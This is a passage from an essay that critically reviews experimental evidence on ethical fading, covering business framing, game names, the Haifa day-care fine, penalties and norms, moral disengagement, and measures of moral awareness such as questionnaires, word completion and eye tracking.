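The groups with neither frame are more important for the theory. People who had seen the smartphone film understated the pot by $19.25, and people who had seen no film by $16.09. Both groups understated it by slightly more than the $15.25 under the business frame, but the differences are well within chance. So the workplace advertisement did not make people detectably less honest, while the children's advertisement made them more honest.

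Ethical fading means that a business frame hides a moral side the person would otherwise have seen. To show this, an experiment would have to find that people with no frame behave fairly well and people with the business frame behave worse. In this experiment, the ethical frame made the moral side more vivid, and the business frame didn't hide it. *Increasing Your Odds*, the University of Notre Dame's popular account of Tenbrunsel's work, quotes her as saying that business "can create a context in which ethical behavior is not as likely to occur". The article bases this on the finding that people lie more after thinking about business decisions than after thinking about ethical ones. That finding is correct, but a reader would naturally assume that thinking about business made people lie more than they otherwise would.

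### Whether business is the default

Rees and colleagues noticed this pattern and suggested that most people may already use a business frame by default, as some critics of management education have argued, and see a choice differently only when prompted. Telling them to think about business would then change nothing, because the fading would have happened before the experiment began.

This may be right. It would fit the task's emphasis on money and explain why so many people lie in a game for no reward. But the experiment contains a small piece of evidence against it. When Rees and colleagues asked the people who had watched the smartphone film what mindset it had put them in, no single answer dominated. They did not report a business frame the way the business group did, yet they understated the pot just as much. Perhaps people are often unaware of their frames, but that would also undermine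 the mindset question as a check that the advertisements had worked.

A more ordinary explanation is that people asked to split imaginary money may treat it as a game in which bluffing is allowed, while a film about helping children may make them want to be kind or guess that the researchers are interested in kindness. These effects could explain the results without a frame having hidden the moral side from the other participants. The default-frame explanation also makes the theory harder to test, because if people normally overlook the moral side, researchers have no ordinary group in which to observe it fading.

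A second experiment, with different cues, did not settle whether a neutral frame works like a business one. Rees and colleagues gave 202 students a minute to describe a picture of a stack of money, the tablets of the Ten Commandments or a fish, and kept 179 after exclusions. Students who had described the tablets understated the pot by $9.01 less than those who had described the money, a difference that Rees and colleagues call marginal. The fish group understated it by $5.66 less than the money group, which puts its average nearer to the Ten Commandments group. But the margin of error ran from $16.72 less to $5.40 more, so the fish group could belong with either. Rees and colleagues concluded that the neutral frame was closely aligned with a business one because they found no significant difference between the two, which is a weak reason in a sample this small.

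Kouchaki and colleagues found that money cues made people behave worse than a control group, which is what ethical fading requires. Rees and colleagues used a picture of money as their cue and could not show that its effect differed from that of a picture of a fish.

### Costs, benefits and the other person

To study how the frames work, Rees and colleagues asked the students after the game to rate how much they had thought about their own advantage and how willing they had been to consider the recipient's wishes. The money group scored higher on the first rating and lower on the second. When Rees and colleagues controlled for these ratings and one for abstract thinking, the gap between the frames shrank from $9.01 to $0.92. They argue that people in a business frame are unaware of other people's concerns.

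The ratings can't establish that, because a person may know what someone else wants and choose not to consider it. The students also gave their ratings after deciding whether to lie, so someone who had just understated the pot might well report, accurately, that he hadn't tried very hard to accommodate the other player.

In the next experiments, Rees and colleagues manipulated people's thinking directly. They asked people online to describe what goes into making a business decision or an ethical one, and then to complete words such as "profit" and "market" or "moral" and "virtue". An earlier test on 100 people had shown that descriptions of business decisions contained much more about costs and benefits, and much less about other people, than descriptions of ethical ones. These were the clearest differences in the paper, though they reflect what people associate with the words rather than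 how they behave.

In one experiment, 137 participants described either an ethical or a business decision, and some then had to list the costs and benefits of their planned offer before playing. Ford's Pinto analysis, which counted 180 deaths at $200,000 each, is a well-known example of such a calculation. Listing costs and benefits raised the average understatement from $5.45 to $22.88 among people who had described an ethical decision. It made no reliable difference among those who had described a business decision, who averaged $21.89 without the exercise and $16.29 with it. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the change in the ethical group, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.009. Even at 0.009, this is the strongest effect on misreporting in any of the writing experiments.

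After a few sentences of calculation, people primed to think about ethics were no longer more honest than the others, so something does seem to have faded. But the exercise asked for the costs and benefits "to you", which invites selfish thinking. A utilitarian's cost-benefit analysis, which counts everyone, might have had quite a different effect. Rees and colleagues cite research in which people who had a lesson on net present value, a method of valuing investments, were greedier and less honest in a later task than people who had done an exercise without calculation. So the wording may not fully explain the effect, but the experiment doesn't show what participants stopped noticing.

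The companion experiment, with 151 people, worked in the opposite direction. Before the game, some participants wrote about how their decisions would affect themselves, and others wrote about the effects on both themselves and the recipient. Under the business frame, the group that wrote about both understated the pot by $12.85, compared with $26.15 for the group that wrote only about themselves. Under the ethical frame, the two groups did not differ reliably, at $10.46 and $6.42.

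This result supports an explanation by attention more than the others do. If thinking about business had made people stop caring about the recipient, asking them to consider him should have done little. Instead, it roughly halved the lying, which suggests that they still cared about him but weren't taking him into account. However, every participant got one of the two prompts, so thinking only about oneself may have increased the lying while considering the recipient had no effect. A group with no prompt would have helped to separate these possibilities. So would a group with no frame, but Rees and colleagues had dropped it after the second experiment because its results looked so similar to the business group's.

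### How much the results can bear

The business group lied more than the ethical group whether Rees and colleagues used films, pictures or writing exercises, as long as they added nothing that interfered with the frame. The gap between the groups ranged from about $7 to about $20. The consistent direction is evidence of a real effect, because chance would not easily produce it.

The results are still fragile. The writing experiments had only about 35 to 50 people in each group. The main test in the first experiment and the key tests in the last three, including one on abstract thinking, all gave p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. If a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, only about a quarter of its significant results should fall in that range, so four out of four would be unusual. Smaller studies produce such values more often, but they also fail to reach significance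 more often, and the second experiment narrowly missed it.

Rees and colleagues disclose that they ran earlier studies testing whether people think more about themselves in a business frame, found no support for the idea, and left those studies out of the paper. The published experiments are therefore a selection of the ones they ran. The effect is probably real but smaller than the published dollar amounts, though no one has yet run a large repeat study to check.

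The stakes were imaginary too. Rees and colleagues reply that payouts may matter less than what people feel others expect of them, and that research comparing real and hypothetical dictator games is inconclusive. Oddly, the lie in this game also earns nothing. The recipient has to accept any offer, so a participant who hands over $20 keeps $67 whether he reports a pot of $87 or of $40. Understating the pot only makes the split look fair. The experiments therefore measured how readily people lie to an imaginary stranger to look generous. A manager who falsifies a sales report to win a bonus has much more to gain, and more reason to notice what he is doing.

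### Legal and technical frames

None of the experiments above assigned participants a technical or legal frame, though many popular examples of fading involve one of these. Müller called the emissions affair a technical problem, and the officials at Hewlett-Packard wanted to know whether their investigation was legal. Participants could choose "legal" in the 1999 emissions scenario, but almost nobody did.

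Sooy (2016), *How the Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, comes closest to comparing legal and ethical frames. The US Securities and Exchange Commission settles many cases without requiring the target to admit fault, and critics say this reduces a fine to a cost of business. Sooy varied whether a prospective sanction assigned fault, how strong it was and whom it targeted, and examined the effects on managers' ethical framing and compliance. The experiment follows the 1999 work on penalties. It treats the ethical frame as a possible result of the law's wording, and doesn't compare people who ask whether something is legal with people who ask whether it is right.

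Kim and Hirsch (2022) found that the name of a regulation can change what people agree to. They randomly assigned negotiators to either a pollution tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. Economic theory suggests that the two can be functionally equivalent, but the negotiators reached more protective policies under the tax. The study examined policy choice, however, and the tax may have suggested different starting points for bargaining.

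There is even less evidence about technical frames. Economists have run many laboratory experiments on emissions trading, but Cason and Raymond (2010) explain that most of them use neutral wording that leaves out the environment, partly because the experimenter can't observe what participants think about environmental policy. These neutrally worded experiments can't show whether a technical frame makes people overlook pollution, because participants are never told about it. To test a technical frame, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts about a harm, present the task to some people as an engineering problem and to others as a plain choice about that harm, and ask both groups what they had noticed. Tests of language models with reframed requests come closer to this design than any of the experiments on people described here.

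## The view that frames change expectations and norms

A student who keeps more of the money after thinking about business may have stopped considering the other player, or she may equally have decided that people in this situation look after themselves and expect others to do the same. On the second explanation, a frame changes what people expect of each other and which rules they think apply, but they still see the moral side of the choice.

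### What the situation calls for

This explanation rests on March's account of how frames guide conduct, which he called the logic of appropriateness. He contrasted it with a logic of consequence, in which people compare the likely results of their options and choose the best. Weber, Kopelman and Messick (2004), in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, used March's idea to explain why people cooperate more than a purely selfish calculation would predict. Messick also co-wrote the standard account of ethical fading, published the same year.

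In their version, people ask themselves, often without noticing, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" To answer, they match the situation to kinds of event they already know. They also draw on their identity, which includes their character and history as well as roles such as parent or teacher. Then they apply a rule, such as a law, a code of ethics or a habit of splitting things equally. Getting as much as possible for oneself is only one of the possible rules.

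Weber and colleagues give the example of a queue for concert tickets, where someone who arrives late goes to the back. At an airport, with her flight about to leave, she may ask the people ahead to let her through, and they may agree. She behaves differently, but she knows both times that pushing in is wrong. If decision frames work like this, a manager who calls something a business decision has switched to another set of rules, as the late passenger did. This would also explain why many people who class a choice as business still behave well, because business has its own norms, such as keeping promises, and they can act decently by following them.

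The theory is loose, though. Weber and colleagues accept that what people want affects how they classify a situation. A student with only macaroni in her cupboard will tend to notice the parts of an experiment that concern money. If she classifies the situation to suit her needs, that is hard to distinguish from self-deception. They also allow that people may apply a rule automatically or after careful thought, so the logic of appropriateness doesn't determine whether people stay aware of the moral side.

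### Wall Street and Community

A simple way to study a frame is to change only a game's name. Researchers often do this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, which is the selfish option.

In the best-known experiment, published by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross in 2004, 48 male college students played seven rounds of a game. Some were told it was the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name, according to the 2023 review *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*. In an early report, the Community players were said to have cooperated more than twice as much as the Wall Street players.

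Mollerstrom recounts in her doctoral thesis that Liberman and colleagues found a similar effect among 40 Israeli pilot trainees, using the names Bursa Game and Kommuna Game. The trainees expected more cooperation from each other in the Kommuna Game. Their flight instructors, who didn't play, expected no such difference, and a separate group of college students failed to predict the large gap in the American version. Players therefore seem to have picked up expectations from the name that onlookers missed, though they may instead have first become more or less generous themselves and then assumed that others felt the same.

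Expectations alone do not easily explain one finding. Trainees who expected the other player to cooperate in the first round were likely to cooperate too in the Kommuna Game, but not in the Bursa Game. This looks like a change in how willing they were to return a kindness, but Mollerstrom points out that they might also have expected cooperation to break down in later rounds.

### How a name could work through beliefs

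In 2012, Mollerstrom, Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and Sara Munkhammar published single-round experiments that tested which explanation was right. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 Swedish kronor, or about $7. If both defected, each earned 20. If only one cooperated, that player earned 5 and the defector 80.

In one of the models they consider, players dislike coming out ahead of someone else. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator bothers a player as much as losing 45 kronor would. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance the other player will cooperate, cooperating is worth 23 kronor to her on average. Defecting brings in 44 on average, but the discomfort reduces its value to her by 18, to 26, so she defects. If she puts the chance at 60 per cent, cooperating is worth 32 and defecting 29, so she cooperates. Her conscience is the same in both cases, so the game's name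 can change her choice just by changing her estimate of what the other player will do.

In the first experiment, 448 first-year students in Sweden played a game called either the Stock Market Game or the Community Game. Among those who played against each other, 26.4 per cent cooperated in the Stock Market Game and 44.9 per cent in the Community Game (p = 0.0015). The rest faced an opponent who knew nothing about the game. A computer chose that opponent's move, cooperating as often as real players had under the same name. Of these students, 26.8 per cent cooperated in the Stock Market Game and 28.7 per cent in the Community Game. The uninformed opponents received real money, so if the Community name had simply made people kinder, the students should have been kinder to them too.

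Mollerstrom and her colleagues then tested whether students wanted to look good to someone who knew what they were doing. They ran the game with 137 more students, whose opponents still made no choice but could see the game and the student's move. There was still no gap. They then had 272 students play in turns, so the second player saw the first player's move and didn't have to guess it. If the Community name made people care more about each other, second players should have returned cooperation more often in that game, but they didn't. The researchers concluded that the names affect beliefs about the other player but not preferences.

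This is the best evidence that a business label can change conduct without hiding anything. Students who defect in the Stock Market Game are as ready as anyone to return cooperation, but they expect less of it. However, Mollerstrom and her colleagues didn't measure beliefs. If the label only changed how likely students thought cooperation was, it would have made the same difference when a computer chose for passive opponents, since the computer cooperated as often as real players did. They can explain why it didn't by assuming that people are generous only towards those they don't take to be selfish, and that a computer's move reveals nothing about the opponent's character. The experiment in which players took turns also had only about 68 students in each role under each name, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

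### Later tests of game names

Later researchers have disagreed about how names work, and even about whether they do. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020), in *Playing a different game*, ran two studies with 1,615 people in total. The Community name raised cooperation when players had two options, but not when they could choose any degree of cooperation. The effect wasn't explained by players' beliefs, which the studies measured, but depended on how strongly players thought their interests conflicted. When the researchers changed that perception separately from the name, cooperation changed too. This supports the idea that people first recognise what kind of situation they are in, and that a player who comes to see the other as an opponent is still aware of him.

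*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that players contributed more in a game called Wall Street than in one called Community, the opposite of the usual effect. The difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for players' beliefs. Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues did not find the usual effect either, which Mollerstrom attributes to the participants' low opinion of their own community. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that business words reliably hide morality. They make more sense if people react to whatever they associate with the game's name.

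The 2023 review also reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich. They played in groups of four, and each player had 20 points to keep or contribute to a fund that multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. In a single round, people contributed a little over half their points whatever the game was called. Over ten rounds, average contributions were 11.2 points in the Community Game, 7.4 in the Wall Street Game and 8.3 when the researchers called it "Game". Compared with the neutral name, the Community name raised contributions, but the Wall Street name did not reliably lower them. Rees and colleagues' experiment with advertisements had the same pattern. But the Zurich researchers ran only two sessions under each name, and players met repeatedly within a session, so one unusually cooperative session could have produced much of the gap.

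Another result from Zurich favours ethical fading. In a separate task, the researchers measured how much weight each person gave to someone else's earnings. In the single round, this measure predicted contributions well under the Community name, with a correlation of 0.64, but poorly under the Wall Street name, at 0.21. Ethical fading would predict the weaker correlation if the Wall Street name stopped people from seeing their values as relevant. But the correlation was nearly as weak, at 0.25, in a version called the Environment Game, where one would expect people's values to matter.

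Expectations about another player's move can't explain Rees and colleagues' results, because the recipient in a dictator game makes no move, but norms might. *Do People Care about Social Context* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) tested labels in dictator games, and the 2023 review reports that superficial labels did not change giving. Yet *Rhetoric matters* (Chang, Chen and Krupka, 2019) found that other changes of wording do affect giving, because the words bring norms to mind. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) found that labelling the options "I cooperate" and "I cheat" increased both cooperation and players' willingness to pay to punish defectors. But bringing a moral norm to mind is nearly the same as pointing out the moral side of the choice, so in such cases the two accounts are hard to tell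 apart.

### A fine for late parents

A fine can also change which rules people think apply. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parent was late. The contract did not mention lateness. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice that parents more than ten minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, on top of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of the seventeenth week, these centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

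Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pickups a week each. The average rose to about 12 in the first four weeks of the fine and 18.5 in the next eight, and it stayed at nearly 19 after the fine ended. In the four centres without a fine, it stayed between 8 and 10. Each centre had about 34 children, so the fine raised the share of late pickups from roughly one in twenty to one in nine, and most parents still came on time.

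Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known explanation is that the fine became a price. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour, to be accepted sparingly. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they wanted without guilt. In a related experiment, students who received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse on an IQ test than students who heard nothing about payment for answers. But if parents were simply buying time, it should have become a favour again when the fine ended. Lateness stayed high, so Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further norm, that something once sold remains a commodity.

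They also offer an explanation in which parents are entirely selfish. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared that repeated lateness would have serious consequences, such as the centre expelling their child. The fine showed them that the owner was mild and that nothing worse was likely to happen. Parents tested this by coming late more often over a few weeks, and they still knew it after the fine was removed. A third possibility is that a teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for another, so once many parents came late, each had less reason to hurry.

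*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) cites the day-care study and Tenbrunsel and Messick's 1999 experiments as evidence that incentives can turn an ethical decision into a business one. On that reading, the fine stopped the parents from thinking about a moral duty. Nobody asked the parents what they were thinking, and Gneezy and Rustichini wrote that their data could not distinguish between the selfish explanation and the one based on norms. The selfish explanation accounts more simply for what happened after the fine ended.

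Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price*, described the situation to survey participants in a written scenario. Participants expected to be late less often under the fine and returned to their earlier answers once it ended. The fine had little effect on their social motivations, and didn't change their worries about the contract in the way Gneezy and Rustichini's theory predicts. These results weaken all the explanations only slightly, because people are bad at predicting their own conduct. Someone imagining a fine may think mainly of the cost, whereas a real parent may also have a meeting to finish.

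### Penalties that strengthen norms

If people treat a penalty as information about the rules, it should sometimes make them stricter with themselves. Most experiments at least find that penalties increase cooperation. Balliet and colleagues combined 187 comparisons from 76 papers on social dilemmas and found that punishment increased cooperation by an average of 0.70 standard deviations. If contributions typically varied by 3 points from person to person, that would add about 2 points. Rewards increased cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

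Incentives also worked better when the people giving them had to pay to do so. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people see someone who pays to punish as caring about the group. But they measured cooperation, and a person can cooperate under threat without thinking he ought to.

Nolan (2016), in *Environmental Policies Can Buttress Conservation Norms*, measured moral attitudes directly. She gave 92 students 10 points each and recommended that they contribute at least 7 to a group fund, comparing the choice to recycling. She then told some students that there was a one-point fee for contributing less, and others that the experimenter required 7 points and would deduct one from anyone caught giving less. Students under either rule contributed more than the rest and disapproved more of people who gave little. When asked whether the decision was economic or ethical, 52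 per cent of them chose ethical, compared with 28 per cent of students with no penalty, which is the opposite of what the theory of ethical fading would predict.

Nolan also surveyed 150 residents of three Massachusetts towns with similar recycling rates. People in the town where recycling was mandatory reported more guilt at the thought of not recycling than people in the town where it was voluntary. Residents of the town with mandatory recycling were also richer and better educated, and only about one in nine of the people she tried to reach took part, so the survey is weak evidence by itself. In both studies, penalties reduced trust because people assumed that others cooperated only to avoid the penalty or to save money.

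Nolan suggests that her results differ from the 1999 ones because a penalty strengthens whatever frame people already have. People may already see recycling as a moral matter, and running a factory or paying for day care as business. She also cites Tim Kurz and colleagues, who found that people break a rule more often, and consider breaking it less wrong, when they see the fine as compensation rather than punishment. The day-care notice called the penalty a "fine", but the centres collected it with the monthly fee, like any other charge.

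*What makes a sanction "stick"?* (2012) compares fines with plain disapproval in an experiment. In groups of four, 84 students decided each round how much of 4 euros to put into a shared fund. Average contributions were 3.18 euros when players could fine each other, 2.55 when they could only express disapproval, and 0.87 when they could do neither. The researchers then pretended that a computer fault had ended the penalties. Contributions fell by 1.73 euros among players who had faced fines and by only 0.65 among those who had faced disapproval. Disapproval seems to have taught people a norm that they followed for a while, whereas fines mostly gave them a reason to contribute only while they could be fined.

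### Hidden or correctly reassessed

These explanations differ most from ethical fading in the case of a person who comes to believe that what she is doing is allowed. Both accounts fit a parent who arrives at half past four and feels no guilt. On the fading account, she is no longer thinking about the teacher, whereas on the norms account, she has considered the teacher and concluded that the payment makes her lateness acceptable.

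Sometimes the new belief is correct. Swedish students who expected little cooperation in the Stock Market Game were right, since barely a quarter of players cooperated. Someone who defected there to avoid cooperating alone had understood the situation. Norms can also change what people owe each other. If everyone in a town, teachers included, came to treat late pickup as an ordinary paid service, arriving late would no longer be inconsiderate.

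But in Haifa the fines went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed behind got no extra pay, so a parent who thought she was buying the teacher's time was mistaken. The notice didn't explain this, but she could have asked. A factory owner who treats a pollution fine as a price makes a worse mistake, because the neighbours who breathe the smoke never agreed to sell their clean air. Rules can release someone from a duty only if the people he owes it to have some part in them, as players in a game do.

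Even a mistaken belief of this kind isn't necessarily ethical fading. A parent who thought about the teacher and wrongly decided that the fine settled the matter failed at what Rest calls moral judgment, not moral sensitivity.

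## The view that people notice and excuse themselves, and how awareness is measured

The Haifa parent who decided that the fine settled the matter had at least thought about the teacher. Another parent might know that she is being unfair but avoid feeling bad by telling herself that the teacher has to tidy up anyway, or that half the class comes late. By the summer she may have forgotten how often she came late.

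The other main rival to ethical fading is the view that people who do wrong usually notice the moral issue, and then justify what they are doing, play it down or forget it.

### Getting round a principle

Moore describes an MBA student who wrote in an essay that theft was wrong and that he would never steal. In the next paragraph he mentioned that he took a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. Even after she pointed out the contradiction, he kept his principle by insisting that this wasn't theft, because Starbucks was a greedy company that overcharged for coffee and the loss would hardly affect it.

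The psychologist Albert Bandura called such manoeuvres moral disengagement. People tell themselves that the act serves a higher purpose, play down the harm, choose a softer word, or shift responsibility to a boss, a group or the victim. Tenbrunsel and Messick list some of these as causes of fading, but a euphemism like "right-sizing" can also comfort a manager who has noticed the people losing their jobs.

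If people need excuses, they should cheat more when one is available. In an experiment Moore recounts, Shaul Shalvi and colleagues paid people as many dollars as the number they reported rolling on a die. Some people rolled once. Others rolled several times but were told to report only the first roll. The second group lied more, especially when a later roll came up high. That high roll shouldn't have mattered to people who saw nothing wrong with misreporting, because they would have needed no excuse.

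Daniel Batson and colleagues had participants assign one task to themselves and another to someone else. One task was pleasant and offered the chance of a bonus, and the other was dull. When the researchers mentioned that earlier participants thought a coin flip was the fairest method, half of the participants flipped a coin. Of those, 90 per cent ended up with the pleasant task, though a fair flip would have given it to about half. They hadn't said beforehand which task each side of the coin stood for, so they could interpret the result as they liked. Anyone who flips a coin has surely noticed that fairness is at stake, so this is some of the best evidence that people notice and excuse themselves.

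Excuses can also come after the act. In a 1958 study, Judson Mills asked schoolchildren what they thought of cheating and then gave them a chance to cheat. Those who cheated became more lenient about it, particularly if they had done it for a small reward.

The evidence that people forget their wrongs is weaker. According to Moore, the clearest experiments found that people who had cheated forgot parts of an honour code but remembered other material as well as anyone. Francesca Gino co-wrote them, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in other papers of hers. She denies misconduct. It would be unwise to rely on these results until other researchers repeat them. Moore also gives a more modest example from her own life. She once kept a subtenant's deposit and remembered an agreement that it would cover wear and tear on the room, until her old flatmate reminded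 her that she had simply been unfair.

Moore groups all of this under self-deception, along with not looking for unwelcome information. The order of events matters more than the label in the dispute about fading. Someone who never looks may never encounter the moral question, but someone who reinterprets or misremembers what he did has usually noticed first that something needed reinterpreting.

### Two buyers, one contract

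Suppose two buyers for a clothing chain each choose the cheaper of two factories, though its file mentions that the managers keep the fire exits locked. One buyer reads this as a detail about the building, like the number of loading bays. The other winces, tells herself that every factory in the district does the same, and signs. Their contracts are identical, and both may sincerely say afterwards that they did nothing wrong.

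In experiments, people who cheat usually cheat only a little. This restraint may come from conscience, since someone who saw nothing wrong would presumably take everything on offer. But people would also cheat only a little if they feared discovery, or if they lost sight of the rule only some of the time.

Experiments that change the situation also don't settle whether people notice the moral issue and excuse themselves or fail to notice it. David Bersoff overpaid participants and watched who kept the money. Fewer kept it when he asked them directly whether they had received the correct amount, or when they learned that a student was paying for the experiment himself. Moore takes this as support for the excusing view, since a direct question makes it harder to find an excuse. But the question would also alert someone who had kept the money without thinking about it.

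The opposite result is just as hard to interpret. Huynh, Stratmann and Rilke (2024), in *No influence of simple moral awareness cues on cheating behaviour*, had 551 people flip a coin 20 times in private. Each reported head earned the participant a ticket in a $50 lottery, and each tail earned one for UNICEF. Some participants first read a reminder that their reports had a moral side, and others read prompts to imagine the hungry children the money could feed. All groups over-reported heads, and none of the reminders made a detectable difference.

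That is what one would expect if the people who cheated already knew what they were doing. But the decision screen had told everyone, reminded or not, that a prize could save 100 malnourished children, so there was little left to remind them of. Huynh and colleagues also didn't measure awareness, so nobody knows whether the reminders raised it.

### Asking the buyer

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they noticed, but the answer depends heavily on when and how the researcher asks.

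Suppose a researcher stops the buyer before she signs and asks whether the choice of factory raises an ethical issue. She thinks of the locked exits and says yes. But the question may have put the idea there, so her answer doesn't show whether she would have noticed the issue on her own, with only a file and a deadline. Butterfield, Treviño and Weaver (2000) gave reason to expect this. They predicted, among other things, that people are more likely to notice a moral issue when its description uses moral terms. Their experiment, with 291 people who gather intelligence on competitors for a living, generally supported their predictions.

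So the researcher waits until the contract is signed to ask. By then the buyer has a decision to defend. "It never crossed my mind" is less damning to admit than "I knew and didn't care", and if she has already half-convinced herself, she may believe it. She could also make the opposite mistake, seeing the danger now and assuming that she saw it then. One set of interviews with financial executives involved in fraud indicated that their first acts may have been unintentional, which fading would explain, but the executives also had a strong motive to remember their acts that way.

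The researcher might instead ask the buyer to describe her reasons, without mentioning ethics, and see whether she brings up the fire exits. If she does, she noticed them. If she doesn't, she may have missed the issue, thought of it and quickly dismissed it, or assumed that a researcher interested in purchasing wanted to hear about prices. She may also have chosen the safer factory and thought the reason too obvious to state. Counting her silence as fading would therefore overstate how often fading happens, whereas asking her directly about ethics would understate it.

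### Questionnaires and word tests

Each existing measure avoids one of these errors but is prone to another. Butterfield and colleagues measured spontaneous mention by asking open questions and looking for moral issues in the answers, so any moral language came from the participants. This is probably still the best method for a single decision, but it misses people who notice a moral issue and don't mention it, and the results depend on how coders classify vague answers. If the buyer writes that a fire "would be a disaster for the brand", one coder may classify this as a moral issue and another as a commercial one.

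In *Moral sensitivity in business* (Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues, 2021), participants imagine that they belong to a company task force and read six short accounts of problems at work. After each account, they rate from 1 to 7 how important it is to consider each of eight statements. Four concern moral values (fairness, loyalty, respect and avoiding harm) and four concern business values (profitability, performance, competition and reputation). The words "ethical" and "moral" don't appear, because they might alert participants. In two samples of 651 and 599 Swiss and German employees, the ratings separated cleanly into a moral group and a business group.

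This avoids the give-away word, but it supplies the moral considerations for people to rate. A buyer who would never have thought of the fire exits can still give 6 out of 7 to a statement about the workers' safety once she has read it. So the test measures how much weight people give to a moral point they are shown, while fading concerns whether they would have noticed it unaided.

Still, the ratings bear on whether business thinking crowds out ethics. People who rated the business statements as important also tended, moderately, to rate the moral ones as important. Schmocker and colleagues conclude that being sensitive to one doesn't stop people from being sensitive to the other. Some of the correlation may come from people who rate everything highly, though the researchers had already dropped about a fifth of respondents for careless or hurried answers. In the earlier version of the test,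 participants had to divide 10 points among the considerations they had picked. Every point for profit was a point less for fairness, so business and ethics would look like rivals whatever people had in mind. The single label in the 1999 studies on weak penalties had the same defect.

Scott Reynolds's moral attentiveness scale, which Auburn University reproduces, measures a person's general tendency to notice and think about moral matters. It has twelve statements, among them "I rarely face ethical dilemmas" and "I like to think about ethics". Seven cover how often a person recognises moral matters and five how much they reflect on them. *The (Un)Happy Moralist* quotes Reynolds's definition, which concerns what someone "chronically perceives and considers", so the scale can't detect a single lapse by a normally attentive person. Respondents must also judge how often they face moral matters,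 which they can't do if the theory of fading is right. Someone who reports rarely facing ethical dilemmas may be correct, or may face one every week and miss it.

Word completion is meant to measure moral awareness without asking about ethics. A participant fills in a fragment such as "_ _ RAL", and a researcher takes "moral" rather than "rural" as a sign that moral ideas came easily to mind. Moore cites a finding that such ideas come less readily to people who cheat, but it is another of Gino's. Even a sound result would not settle whether people notice the moral side of a choice and excuse themselves, because "moral" may come to mind for reasons unrelated to the choice, and someone constructing an excuse has the word in mind too. The task might also prompt the idea itself. Rees and colleagues used word completion only to strengthen the frames they had assigned.

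Andrew Dill, Anis Triki and Stu Westin tried to measure fading itself in a chapter of *Advances in Accounting Behavioral Research* (2022). In each of 12 rounds, participants sold an asset to an online buyer and could earn more by overstating its quality. A questionnaire afterwards measured how far ethics had faded for them and how Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic their attitudes were. Participants who scored higher on Machiavellianism or psychopathy lied more. Fading was higher in the more Machiavellian participants and lower in the more psychopathic ones, and it statistically accounted for part of the link between Machiavellianism and lying, but not the link between psychopathy and lying.

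The result for psychopathy fits the theory, since a person who doesn't care about a principle has no need to lose sight of it. The other result is harder to explain, because calculating, manipulative people are among the last one would expect to lie without noticing. They are also especially likely to say, once they have the money, that they hadn't thought about ethics, so the questionnaire may have recorded their excuses rather than what they noticed when they lied.

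### Eyes and pupils

With eye tracking, researchers don't have to ask participants anything. Andrea Pittarello, Margarita Leib, Tom Gordon-Hecker and Shaul Shalvi used it for *Justifications Shape Ethical Blind Spots* (2015). Participants saw six dice on a screen and had to report the one nearest to a marked spot. The researchers paid some of them according to the number they reported and others for accuracy. Those paid by the number reported correctly in about 84 per cent of trials, and those paid for accuracy in about 90 per cent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ambiguous Situations Make It Easier to Justify Ethical Transgressions*. Participants paid by the number were more likely to report the second-nearest die when it showed a higher number, which earned them more. On those trials they looked at that die for longer and at the correct one for less time.

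In a second experiment, people made these profitable mistakes more often when the spot lay almost midway between two dice. This may be the closest laboratory work has come to a lie that the liar doesn't know about. If the spot is nearly halfway between a 2 and a 5, someone whose eyes rest on the 5 could honestly believe that the 5 is closer. But someone who knows that the 5 is farther away could also use the doubt as a good excuse, so the result fits both accounts. The effect was also fairly small, since the group paid by the number made only about six more errors per hundred reports.

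The Psychonomic Society's *Cheating honestly* describes an experiment in which Pittarello and another team then removed most of the ambiguity. Thirty-two people saw pairs of playing cards and had to say whether one was a Joker. Each Joker they reported cost them a dollar, so a fully honest participant would leave with nothing and one who never admitted to a Joker would leave with $60. On average, they denied about 30 per cent of the Jokers and kept about $18. People with no incentive to cheat got 99.5 per cent right, and nobody reported a Joker that wasn't there, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the denials.

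When participants cheated, they looked at the Joker fewer times and more briefly. Perhaps the number card caught their attention and the false report followed, as the idea of a blind spot implies. Or perhaps they decided to cheat and then avoided looking at the card that showed their report was false. The Psychonomic Society writer leans towards the second explanation, because people began more or less honestly and missed more Jokers as their losses grew. If the number card had been drawing their attention, it should have done so from the start. This is a fair point, though a habit of looking at the better card could also develop with practice.

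Bodily arousal should help distinguish the two accounts, because people who are blind to their own cheating have nothing to be nervous about. To compare the accounts directly, Hochman, Glöckner and colleagues (2015), in *I can see it in your eyes*, recorded both pupil size and gaze. Participants judged which half of a square held more dots, and one half paid more whether or not it was the right answer. Arousal rose at the very start of cheating responses, which the researchers take as a sign that people are on some level aware of doing wrong. But participants' attention also favoured the profitable side in ways that made them less likely to see unwelcome information. The researchers conclude that cheating causes tension, which people reduce both by looking selectively beforehand and by justifying themselves afterwards.

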